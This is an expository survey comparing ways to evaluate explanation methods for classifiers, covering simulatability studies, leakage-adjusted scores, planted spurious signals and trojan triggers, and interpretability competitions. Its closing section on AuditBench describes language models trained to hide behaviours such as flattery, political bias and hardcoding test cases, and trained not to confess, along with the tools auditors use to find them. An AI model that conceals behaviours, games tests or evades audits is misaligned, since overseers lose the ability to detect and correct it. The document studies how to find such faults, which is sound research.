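*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations of image classifiers with two tasks. In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four candidate classes and tried to pick the correct class without seeing which one the model had chosen. The main studies used photographs of birds from 200 species, which few people can tell apart, and also left out the species' names so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. Fifty people from Mechanical Turk took part for each explanation method and task.

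Two of the four methods, Grad-CAM (which Colin and colleagues also tested) and BagNet, produce heatmaps. BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small patches of the photograph, and its heatmap shows that evidence for each class. The other two methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, are classifiers that compare the photograph with prototypes, which are patches of training images that the model has learned to treat as typical. ProtoPNet scores how well the photograph matches each species' prototypes, while ProtoTree works through a decision tree, checking for one prototype at each branch.

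| Method | Accepted when right (%) | Accepted when wrong (%) | Gap (points) | Picked the correct species out of four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 19.6 | 54.5 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 18.0 | 45.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 5.2 | 71.2 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 3.2 | 33.8 |

The first three columns of figures come from the agreement task. With every method, participants accepted most of the wrong predictions, so the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong predictions is more informative than either rate alone. Someone who accepted everything would have a gap of zero. By that measure the order is ProtoPNet, BagNet, Grad-CAM, ProtoTree, with Grad-CAM barely useful. In the distinction task, on photographs that the model had classified correctly, Grad-CAM is best by a wide margin, followed by ProtoPNet, BagNet and ProtoTree.

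Chance probably does not explain the change. Based on the published standard deviations, Grad-CAM's 16.7-point lead over ProtoPNet in the distinction task is about 2.6 standard errors. In the agreement task, people accepted wrong predictions 13.6 points more often with Grad-CAM than with ProtoPNet, which is about 2.2 standard errors. But these two comparisons were picked from several, and Kim and colleagues mostly test each method against chance, not against the other methods. They designed the distinction task to counter confirmation bias by having participants weigh several explanations at once. A heatmap that covers a bird may look convincing alone but less convincing beside a better one.

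Grad-CAM's advantage also depended on the model being right. When the model was wrong, participants picked the correct species 26.4% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet, compared with 25% for guessing. Kim and colleagues did not run this version for the two prototype methods. When asked instead which species the model had chosen for such photographs, participants were right 53.6% of the time with Grad-CAM and 30.0% with BagNet. A team measuring simulatability would therefore pick Grad-CAM, while a team that wanted people to find the right answer when the model errs would have little reason to pick either.

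BagNet always predicts the class whose heatmap shows the most evidence, so participants could have found its answer by comparing the four heatmaps. Oddly, they found it only about half the time, even when the model was right. Leaking the answer therefore inflates a score only if evaluators can use the leaked information.

In separate studies with photographs of everyday objects, Kim and colleagues added the name of the photograph's true class but still did not name the four options. On correctly classified photographs, accuracy in the distinction task fell slightly, from 51.2% to 49.2% with Grad-CAM and from 38.4% to 34.8% with BagNet, and the order stayed the same.

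The way HIVE displayed the two prototype methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, may have hurt their results. Kim and colleagues simplified both methods' explanations after pilot participants found the full versions overwhelming. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), which proposes a different human evaluation, objects that HIVE hid the activation values and sorted the prototypes by class, whereas many of these models work in the opposite way. If the objection is right, the two methods' rankings are partly due to HIVE's interface.

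### Adjusting a score for leakage

Evaluators who see an explanation but not the answer can't simply accept everything, but they can exploit leakage. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a score that corrects for it. They studied explanations in ordinary sentences and used T5, a language model, as the evaluator. The calculation has five steps:

1. The evaluator predicts the model's answer from the question alone.
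2. The evaluator predicts it again from the question and the explanation.
3. The evaluator predicts it once more from the explanation alone. If this prediction is right, the item counts as leaking.
4. The researchers average the change from step 1 to step 2 among the leaking items, and do the same for the rest. An item counts as 1 if the explanation turned a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 otherwise.
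5. They average the two results, giving both groups equal weight however many items each contains.

One question in their data asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and "exhaustion" is among the choices. The explanation reads "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". T5 could predict the answer from that sentence without the question, so the item counts as leaking. T5 had failed to predict the answer from the question alone, so the item adds 1 to its group.

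The share of leaking items is p, the average change among them is G₁, and the average change among the rest is G₀. The raw gain is pG₁ + (1 − p)G₀, and the adjusted gain is (G₁ + G₀)/2. The table shows both gains, in percentage points, for two invented methods.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of items that leak | 80% | 30% |
| Gain on leaking items | 20 | 20 |
| Gain on other items | −5 | 5 |
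| Raw gain | 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 5 = **15** | 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = **9.5** |
| Adjusted gain | (20 − 5)/2 = **7.5** | (20 + 5)/2 = **12.5** |

Method A leads by 5.5 points on raw gain but trails by 5 on adjusted gain. Its explanations mislead the evaluator when they don't give the answer away, but such items are rare, so they have little effect on the raw gain. Both calculations use the same evaluator predictions, so the reversal comes from the metric, not the context.

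Hase and colleagues found a similar reordering on a set of commonsense questions. They compared human-written explanations with explanations from four systems. In two systems, a single model learned both to answer and to explain. In the other two, a separate model wrote explanations that the answering model then read.

| Source of the explanations | T5's accuracy with question and explanation (%) | Adjusted score, with 95% interval |
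|---|---|---|
| Single model, explaining an answer it has already chosen | 92.3 | −1.3 ± 4.0 |
| People | 90.1 | 14.7 ± 3.8 |
| Separate explainer, one explanation for each possible answer | 88.5 | 10.3 ± 3.4 |
| Separate explainer, given only the question | 82.2 | 3.8 ± 1.8 |
| Single model, explaining without reference to its answer | 81.1 | −7.1 ± 3.6 |

The system with the highest raw accuracy drops to fourth of five. Its explanations leaked on about 86% of the questions, and because the leaking and non-leaking groups were weighted equally, each question without a leak counted about six times as much as one with a leak. Leakage doesn't explain the whole drop, because raw accuracy doesn't subtract what T5 could guess from the question alone, and that baseline can differ between systems.

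In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) doubt that averaging the two groups solves the problem. If every explanation leaks, the group without leaks is empty and the score is undefined. If all but one leak, half the score depends on a single item, and worthless explanations can score well. Suppose an evaluator guesses 70% of answers from the question alone, and a system's explanations state the answer on 999 of 1,000 questions. The gain on those questions is about 30 points. If the last explanation makes no difference, the adjusted gain is (30 + 0)/2 = 15, which beats both methods in the invented example. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) repeats the objection but still uses the score in its experiments.

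Real data can come close to this extreme case. According to estimates made with T5, the explanations people wrote leaked on about 85% of the commonsense questions and about 97% of the items in a second dataset, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Hase and colleagues do not consider leaking a fault in itself, since a good explanation often makes the answer obvious. Excluding leaky explanations would remove most of what people write, but if they are kept, half the score depends on the few explanations that don't leak.

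T5's sorting of items by leakage is also rough. Three of the researchers did T5's task on 600 items, and their judgments about leakage matched T5's on 78% of them. The researchers could guess the answer from the explanation alone for 87 of the 214 items that T5 had classed as not leaking. Their scores for individual items correlated only moderately with T5's (a rank correlation of 0.29). An adjusted ranking based on T5's predictions might therefore differ from one based on people's predictions.

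Asking people to rate the explanations doesn't avoid the problem either. Hase and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers rate explanations from one to five, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether T5 could identify the answer from the explanation alone.

### Taking the explanations away at test time

Pruthi and colleagues prefer to show explanations only during training. Their evaluators, called students, were language models that learned to imitate a film-review classifier. The students trained on the classifier's answers, with or without highlighted words that supposedly explained them, and then predicted its answers on new reviews without highlights. An explanation that merely encodes the answer for one review doesn't help a student predict the answer for another.

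To check this, Pruthi and colleagues made up a trivial explanation that highlighted the first 10% of the words if the classifier's answer was positive and the next 10% if it was negative. Anyone who saw it at test time could read off every answer. For one type of student trained on 1,000 reviews, accuracy was 91.5% without explanations, 82.8% with the trivial ones and 93.9% with the best real method, which highlighted the words that the classifier's attention mechanism weighted most. The protection wasn't perfect, as a smaller student trained on 4,000 reviews scored 77.4% with trivial explanations and 71.1% with none, though the difference was not statistically significant.

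Removing explanations at test time also lets students solve the task themselves. The film classifier was right on 93.5% of reviews, so a student that judged every review correctly would agree with it 93.5% of the time without knowing anything specific about the classifier. Some of the benefit of an explanation may come from teaching the student to recognize a positive review.

In their experiment with people, Pruthi and colleagues chose reviews so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. Thirty crowdworkers studied 40 reviews with explanations, then predicted the classifier's answers on 20 reviews without explanations. Their accuracy averaged 75% after seeing random highlights, 69% with attention and 68% with LIME. This order is nearly the reverse of what the results with language models would suggest, but each group had only ten people and none of the differences was significant.

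Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, chose a task that people can hardly do themselves, which is telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are right only about 60% of the time, while the study's classifiers reached almost 90% accuracy. The 173 participants guessed the classifier's answer, saw it, and then edited the review to make the classifier less confident. They saw explanations only during their training, after each guess. The table shows the five arms that used BERT, a language model fine-tuned for this task.

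| Explanation during training | Correct guesses of the classifier's answer (%) | Drop in the classifier's confidence after test edits (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1 | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4 | 6.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6 | 10.4 |
| Word weights from a simpler model that imitates BERT | 60.5 | 14.9 |
| The same weights plus a list of 40 telling words | 55.7 | 23.6 |

None of the explanations significantly improved people's guesses. But in the editing task, participants who had seen the word list did significantly better than those who had seen no explanation. The word-list group was the least accurate at guessing, though that may be chance. An editing task can show participants the classifier's answer, because knowing it doesn't tell them which words to change.

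### Anonymous class names

Most tasks are more familiar to evaluators than spotting fake reviews. For familiar tasks, researchers can instead hide the class names, so that evaluators who recognize a surgeon's biography still don't know which label to choose. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) compared real and anonymous class names, using language models as evaluators.

ConSim tested concept-based explanations. A concept here is a pattern in a model's internal activations, and the explanation shows it as a handful of words that trigger it. One concept in a classifier of professions appeared as "attorneys", "attorney", "lawyers", "lawyer" and "counsel". ConSim compared five of the many mathematical ways to split activations into concepts, along with a baseline that treated each neuron as a concept and another with no explanation.

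Each test had three phases. The evaluator first read a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that mattered for each class. It then studied 20 texts with the classifier's answers, sometimes with the concepts behind each answer. Last, it predicted the classifier's answers on 20 new texts without any explanations. The classifier was wrong on half of the 40 texts, so an evaluator that always gave the true class would score about 0.5. The anonymous versions replaced the class names with labels, so "surgeon" became "Class_0" in both the examples and the evaluator's answers.

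Poché and colleagues ranked the methods by how many of the others each one beat across matched tests. These are the ranks with GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator, combining tests with real and anonymous names:

| Method | Professions | IMDB film reviews | Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | Emotions in tweets | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative matrix factorization | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
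| Independent component analysis | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Single neurons | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| No explanation | 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Principal component analysis | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Singular value decomposition | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

The same method ranked first on every dataset, and two Gemini models also ranked it first on a smaller set of tests. The rank of "no explanation" varied widely. Every method beat it on professions, but only one did on IMDB.

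The class names mattered more than these ranks suggest. With real names, Poché and colleagues found no clear difference between tests with and without explanations, and they suspected that GPT-4o-mini was classifying the texts itself. The explanations clearly helped when the names were anonymous, so the evidence that concepts are useful at all came from those tests.

### A baseline that only names the class

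*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examined both results by repeating the ConSim tests on six datasets with four other language models. It also added feature attributions and written explanations.

With real class names, explanations again made little difference. For three of the four evaluators (Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4), concepts generally raised the score by only one to three points out of 100. For the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, every kind of explanation lowered the score. Methods that gave very different explanations could still get the same average score. For the class "dentist", one method's leading concept appeared as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", and another's as "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor", which was marked as counting against the class. Both methods averaged 0.712 on the group of classes that included dentists.

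Evaluators could also score well with no information about the classifier. On several datasets, they scored above 0.7 after reading only the task description and the class names. To see what that implies, let a be the evaluator's rate of agreement with the classifier where the classifier was right, and e the rate where it was wrong. Each kind makes up half the texts, so

score = (a + e)/2.

A score of 0.7 means that a + e = 1.4. Since a cannot be more than 1, e must be at least 0.4, so the evaluator gave the same wrong answer as the classifier on at least 40% of the classifier's errors. If it agreed on only 90% of the texts that the classifier got right, it must have given the same wrong answer on half of the errors.

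An evaluator that has seen none of the classifier's answers can still match its errors if the same texts mislead both. For example, both might answer "professor" for the biography of a surgeon who teaches at a university. Some of the classes were also easy to confuse, because Poché and colleagues had picked groups of professions and emotions that the classifiers often mixed up. A score of 0.7 after an explanation therefore doesn't show that the explanation worked.

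On IMDB, the evaluators were so good at judging sentiment that they predicted the classifier's answers poorly. Given only the class names, they identified the true sentiment of more than 90% of the reviews, but they agreed with the classifier on only 45% to 53%, with or without explanations. Telling evaluators to imitate the classifier even when they disagreed with it generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most on a dataset that separates similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the evaluators could not easily find the right answer on their own.

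Poché and colleagues think the evaluators relied mainly on what they already knew about the task. They leave open whether the evaluators ignored useful explanations or the explanations were of little use.

Anonymous class names are meant to block this shortcut. To test whether they do, Poché and colleagues invented a baseline called classes-as-concepts, whose only concepts are the real class names. When the evaluator sees the real names, it learns only that the concept for "surgeon" is "surgeon". When the names are anonymous, it learns that the concept for "Class_0" is "surgeon", which is enough for it to go back to classifying the texts itself. This mapping would be correct for any classifier of those professions, good or bad, so it contains no information about the particular classifier being explained.

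With real class names and Qwen-3.5-9B as the evaluator, classes-as-concepts ranked in the lower middle and averaged within 0.002 of the score with no explanation. No two methods differed by more than about 0.02. With anonymous class names, classes-as-concepts ranked first and significantly beat every real method. It scored 0.138 higher than no explanation. The best real method, a sparse autoencoder, scored about 0.116 higher than no explanation, which was 0.022 below classes-as-concepts.

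The sparse autoencoder ranked above the baseline with real names and below it with anonymous ones. The context caused this reversal, although the autoencoder's lead with real names was tiny. The reversal also casts doubt on the real methods' gains. Words like "Dentistry" and "teeth" identify the hidden class almost as well as its name does, so some of that 0.116 probably comes from decoding the labels. Removing the class names from the explanations would not help much, because synonyms and related words would still reveal them.

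All these evaluators were fairly small language models, with under 15 billion parameters, and none used step-by-step reasoning. Stronger models might make better use of the explanations. Applying the results to people is an inference, and ConSim says there is no proof that human evaluators would rank the methods the same way.

People can take the first shortcut, since anyone who knows what dentists do can classify a biography. Pruthi's small human study fits this. Crowdworkers who had seen random highlights scored 75% on reviews where the classifier was wrong half the time, so by the same arithmetic they matched at least half of its errors. But they had also seen 40 of its answers and may have learned from them.

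People may not decode anonymous labels as thoroughly as a language model does. They would have to remember what each label stood for across many examples, and Kim's participants often missed an answer that BagNet's heatmaps showed them. A team planning a human study with anonymous names could measure this directly by adding an arm whose explanations only name the class.

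## Telling evaluators what fault to look for

Anyone testing whether a technique exposes a model's faults has to decide how much to tell evaluators about the fault in advance. For example, an engineer deciding whether to approve a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays may not know that it relies on a tag that one hospital adds to its images. If a colleague warns her about tags, she can pick X-rays that have one, request a heatmap for the diagnosis associated with the tag, and see whether the tag is highlighted. Without the warning, she has to come across a tagged X-ray by chance, request a heatmap for the right diagnosis, and realize that the tag is more than a harmless detail. If heatmaps reliably highlight tags, she can use them to check a suspicion that the model relies on tags, but they may never lead her to suspect it.

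An evaluator who is told what fault to look for has to test only one hypothesis. Without that hint, the evaluator must first come up with the hypothesis from a very large number of possibilities. A technique can be good for checking for a named fault but useless for finding an unnamed one, so its rank may depend on whether evaluators get the hint.

### Planted tags, stripes and blurs

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) devised this example in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, for which they deliberately built models with such faults. They used hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. To plant a fault, they added a signal (a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of a single class. They then added the signal to images that the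 model had put in other classes and counted how often the model switched its answer to the class trained with that signal. They counted models that switched more than 85% of the time as faulty, and those that switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class as healthy.

They tested three types of explanation:

- Feature attributions, in the form of heatmaps from four methods.
- Concept activation, using a method called TCAV. The user chooses a concept, such as "hospital tag", and collects images that show it. TCAV then scores how strongly the concept affects a given class.
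- Training point ranking, which lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

For heatmaps, the researchers used a measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for bone age:

| Method | Faulty model's heatmap vs. the tag | Healthy model's heatmap vs. the tag | Faulty vs. healthy model, images without tags | Faulty model's heatmap vs. the blur |
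|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

The first column, the known spurious signal detection measure, represents someone who knows about the tag. Guided Backpropagation does best on it because its heatmaps match the tag most closely. The third column, the cause-for-concern measure, represents someone who doesn't know about the tag and has only ordinary images. A high score on this measure is bad because it means the faulty model's heatmaps look normal, and Guided Backpropagation comes last. It also came first on the first measure and last on the second for the knees and the dogs. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that methods of this kind respond little to a network's later layers, which may be why Guided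 Backpropagation's heatmaps look alike whatever the model has learned. The two columns measure different things and involve no people, so they only give a reason to expect a reversal among human evaluators.

With the other three methods, the faulty model's heatmaps did differ from the healthy model's even on images without tags. The engineer could hardly use this difference, because she has only one model. She would need a healthy copy for comparison and would have to know how much the heatmaps of two healthy copies normally differ.

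Naming the fault also risks false alarms, because an engineer who had heard about tags could easily reject a good model. The second column shows that a healthy model's heatmaps highlighted the tag too, though the model wasn't relying on it. With the plain gradient method on dog photographs, the healthy model's heatmaps matched the tag better than the faulty model's did (0.76 against 0.71).

Telling evaluators what fault to look for doesn't help if the technique cannot display it. No heatmap method scored above 0.35 for the blur on any dataset. When the researchers tested for each signal as a concept, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes with few false alarms but missed the blur. When they tested only clinical concepts, such as the wrist, the faulty and healthy models were statistically indistinguishable. Training point ranking was the only type of technique to pick up all three signals,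 though someone first had to choose a test image that contained the signal.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals. The table gives median ratings, with asterisks on those the paper marks as statistically significant.

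| Explanation | Healthy model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Healthy model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Training points | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The researchers conclude that only people who had both TCAV and the warning rejected faulty models. If so, the warning turned a three-way tie into a lead for TCAV, widening the gap between techniques without reversing their order. TCAV should gain the most from a warning because it can only test concepts that somebody has thought of.

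The uninformed group's ratings can also be read less pessimistically. Even without a warning, people rated the faulty model a point lower with any of the explanations than with none. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, they still gave the healthy model a 4. The warning lowered TCAV users' ratings of both models by a point, so it may have made them generally more suspicious without making them better at telling the two apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

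### Information that people may not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations do contain useful information about unknown signals. They object that Adebayo's measures are hard to interpret and can't be compared across types of explanation, because each type needs its own measure of similarity. They replace the human user with a classifier that predicts from a single explanation whether it came from a faulty or a healthy model.

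The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier sees equal numbers of explanations from both kinds of model, its average loss in bits is

loss = 1 − D + K.

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations, which is 0 if they are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap. K is the extra loss from the classifier's imperfections. With a perfect classifier, K would be 0 and D could be calculated from the loss. Real classifiers were not good enough for that, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead, where 50% means the classifier could not tell the two sets apart.

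For each planted signal, the researchers trained 100 faulty and 100 healthy models to recognize simple computer-generated shapes. They trained the classifier on the explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. The table shows its accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and signal | Heatmaps | Influential training examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9 | 88.7 | 71.5 |
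| dSprites, stripe | 83.1 | 88.1 | 70.7 |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7 | 79.5 | 74.4 |
| 3dshapes, square | 100 | 67.5 | 59.5 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6 | 86.7 | 72.0 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7 | 70.3 | 56.9 |

For all three signals, influential examples lead on one dataset and heatmaps lead on the other. The margins of error are about 4 points, so the order is clear on 3dshapes but less certain for the stripe on dSprites. On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate when given heatmaps of images that did not contain the signal and belonged to unrelated classes.

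A person probably could not do this. Cardozo and colleagues see no obvious clue in those heatmaps that a human could use, though they did not test this with people. The classifier was also trained on labeled explanations from 140 models, half of which had the fault it had to detect, and the engineer has no such examples. The signal was therefore not new to the classifier, even though some of the test images lacked it. The study shows that the heatmaps contain the information, which Adebayo's results had left in doubt, but not that anyone could use it to find a fault nobody has thought of.

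### Choosing the fault from a list

Evaluators can also get a hint from the form of the question. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 faults called trojans in an image classifier. Each trojan has a trigger that makes the classifier give a particular wrong answer. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the classifier label any image "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as wood grain, and four were everyday objects, such as a fork that made the classifier answer "cicada".

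The researchers first tried 16 feature attribution methods on images that already contained a patch, and measured how well each heatmap matched the patch's location. Only Occlusion consistently beat a simple edge detector, though five other methods beat the detector on average. The plain gradient method was among these six, but Guided Backpropagation was not. In Adebayo's test with known tags, Guided Backpropagation had beaten the plain gradient. The two studies used different models, signals and similarity measures, so the conflict can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

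Having images with the trigger is already a large hint. Casper and colleagues put a given patch into about one in 3,000 training images, so someone who looked at heatmaps for 100 random training images would have only about a 3% chance of seeing it. The main experiment therefore tested feature synthesis methods, which need no such images. They generate or search for pictures that push the classifier toward a chosen answer. If the pictures for "cicada" look like forks, the user has reason to suspect that forks trigger that answer.

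One thousand people took part, 100 for each of nine methods and 100 for all nine combined. For each trojan, they saw ten pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best individual methods were two versions of robust feature-level adversaries, which use an image generator to make misleading patches, and SNAFUE, which searches for natural images with a similar effect. None averaged 50% correct, and no method worked for the style trojans.

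Choosing from eight options is much easier than finding a trigger from scratch. If the trigger could be any of 1,000 common objects, naming it would take about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000). Choosing among eight takes 3 bits, so the list supplies the other 7. A vague picture can then be enough. Carnegie Mellon University's *SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition Submission* (2024), a later entry on the same trojans, captioned the strawberry patch only as a close-up of some partly eaten fruit. That caption is enough to identify the trigger if only one option is a fruit, but it is almost no help if all eight are.

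The wrong options could change which method ranks first. For example, one method might produce pictures with the trigger's color but no clear shape, while another produces the right shape in the wrong colors. Users of the first will do better if the options differ in color, and users of the second if they differ in shape. Casper and colleagues chose wrong options that resembled the trigger in color, meaning or both, and acknowledge that the results may depend on the survey's design.

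They also warn that multiple choice can make a failed method look successful. Pictures from a method called TABOR were essentially noise, but the noise may have looked slightly more like the right option than like the others. Subtracting the 12.5% expected from random guessing doesn't fix this, because people shown noise don't choose at random. A placebo arm with the same eight options would show how often people pick the right answer for such reasons.

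### Naming the fault without a list

The same classifier contained four more trojans whose triggers the researchers kept secret. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report a contest with two challenges. One was to beat the earlier record of 49% with crowdworkers choosing from the eight options. The other was to name the secret triggers by any means, with no list to choose from. These were the entrants' guesses:

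| Entry and method | Spoon (causes "lawn mower") | Carrot (causes "drum") | Chair (causes "coho salmon") | Potted plant (causes "punching bag") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen, SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Tagade and Rumbelow, Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| Moore and colleagues, FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Nicolson, TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
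| Yun and colleagues, RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |

SNAFUE had been among the best methods when people chose from a list, but its user named only one of the four secret triggers. Two of the wrong guesses were barrels and boxing gloves, which might push a classifier toward "drum" and "punching bag" even without a trojan, because barrels look like drums and boxing gloves go with punching bags. The earlier survey's wrong options resembled the trigger rather than the class it caused, so people choosing from a list would rarely have seen such tempting wrong answers.

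The top rankings in the two challenges partly match. Yun's method set a new record with crowdworkers and found all four secret triggers. Nicolson's also found all four, yet MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists it third for the crowdworker challenge, behind Moore's, which found three. If that list is in order of score, Nicolson's and Moore's methods swapped places between the challenges. But one extra trigger out of four is weak evidence, and the tasks differed in more than whether evaluators had a list of possible triggers. The crowdworkers were members of the public looking at ten pictures or captions, while the entrants were specialists who could explore the classifier as they liked.

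The entrants also knew that there were four triggers to find and, apparently, which wrong answer each one caused. The two entries that found all four also compared the faulty classifier with a clean one. TextCAVs, for example, ranks concepts by how much more they affect the faulty classifier than the clean one, which would remove ordinary associations like boxing gloves. The engineer in the X-ray example doesn't have a clean version to compare with.

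### Heatmaps and an undisclosed mistake

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tested whether heatmaps help people notice a fault that nobody has pointed out. They recruited 43 people with some machine learning experience and gave them two models that were supposed to detect buses and trains. One had learned from mislabeled images and actually detected cars, vans and trucks. Participants studied 32 examples, then answered 15 questions about which model would do better, mostly on particular images. Some saw heatmaps only while studying, some also saw them with the questions, and some never saw any. Im and colleagues also handmade "oracle" heatmaps designed to give away the answer.

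| Heatmap | Accuracy, shown while studying only (%) | Accuracy, also shown with the questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0 | 48.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6 | 66.7 |
| Oracle | 72.2 | 75.6 |

People without heatmaps got 67.8% right. SmoothGrad ranks first in one column and last in the other, a drop of 31 points. Neither SmoothGrad result differed significantly from no heatmap after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Each group had only five to seven people, and the published margins of error are about as wide as they would be if all the answers were treated as independent. A few unusual participants could have produced the whole pattern. Label leakage can't explain SmoothGrad's drop, since accuracy was lower when people saw the heatmaps with the questions.

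Participants also described the models in their own words, which is closer to finding a fault than choosing between models is. Five of the 12 people shown oracle heatmaps mentioned that one model gave false positives on cars or other vehicles, compared with three of the 24 shown real heatmaps and one of the six shown none. The oracle heatmaps therefore helped more people describe the fault, but did not significantly improve their choices between the models.

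In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's answer. When the model had found no bus or train in the original, blurring didn't change its answer. Five of the six people without heatmaps described this pattern, compared with three of the 24 who had SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. If heatmaps made no difference, a gap that large would occur about one time in 500, though this comparison is one of several the researchers could have made. Im and colleagues suggest that people who read each heatmap closely may miss simpler patterns.

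### Hidden behaviors in language models

Finding an unnamed fault is harder still in a language model, where it may appear only in certain conversations. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to hide one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. In the main experiments, the investigators were not people but AI agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Each agent questioned a model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the behavior. Another AI model decided whether any guess was right.

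The agents succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a helper model writes many varied text openings, and the model under investigation continues them outside the usual chat format. A tool that pushes a model's internal activations toward honesty lowered success to 22.3%.

The results also depended on how the researchers trained the behavior into the model. They used either documents describing the behavior or conversations demonstrating it. They then trained the models not to confess by having them imitate discreet answers, and in some cases also penalized confessions. On models trained with documents and imitation alone, the five tools that read or change activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with penalties, agents using the same tools scored 3.5 to 3.8 points lower than with chat alone. Their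 ranking against chat therefore reversed, although the averages may hide differences between tools. The text-continuation tool reached 82.6% even with penalties when the behavior came from documents. On models trained with conversations and penalties, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

AuditBench also separates recognizing evidence of a named fault from finding the fault. To develop their tools, Sheshadri and colleagues told an AI classifier what the hidden behavior was and had it judge whether each piece of a tool's output pointed to it. They set the strength of the honesty tool partly by this test, yet that tool did the most harm when agents had to find the behavior themselves. With the tool applied, models' outputs often included confessions to misconduct they hadn't engaged in. A classifier that has been told the behavior can ignore these false confessions, but the agents wasted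 time following them up.

Agents also missed good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A tool showed activity related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong clue for anyone who knows the behavior. The agents responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding. A stronger agent or a human expert might have followed the clue, so the tools could rank differently with other investigators.

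### Matching the hint to the intended use

A sensible rule is to give evaluators the hints that future users will have, and no others.

| Hint | Where it appeared | Users who would have it |
|---|---|---|
| The fault's name | Adebayo's informed group | Staff checking for a fault that has already caused trouble elsewhere |
| Images that contain the trigger | Casper's test of 16 heatmap methods | Engineers investigating a recorded failure |
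| A list of candidate faults | Casper's survey with eight options | Auditors working from a checklist |
| A clean copy of the model | Two of the competition entries | Teams that hold the original of a model someone has modified |
| Only that some fault exists | AuditBench | Investigators who have seen unexplained bad results |

Most people who approve models don't know whether a model has a fault. To represent them, a study has to include healthy models and let evaluators answer that nothing is wrong. Otherwise, the study would not penalize a technique that makes every model look suspicious. Healthy models matter just as much when evaluators know which fault to look for, because a technique can appear to show that fault where it doesn't exist. Adebayo's heatmaps, for example, highlighted tags that the model ignored.

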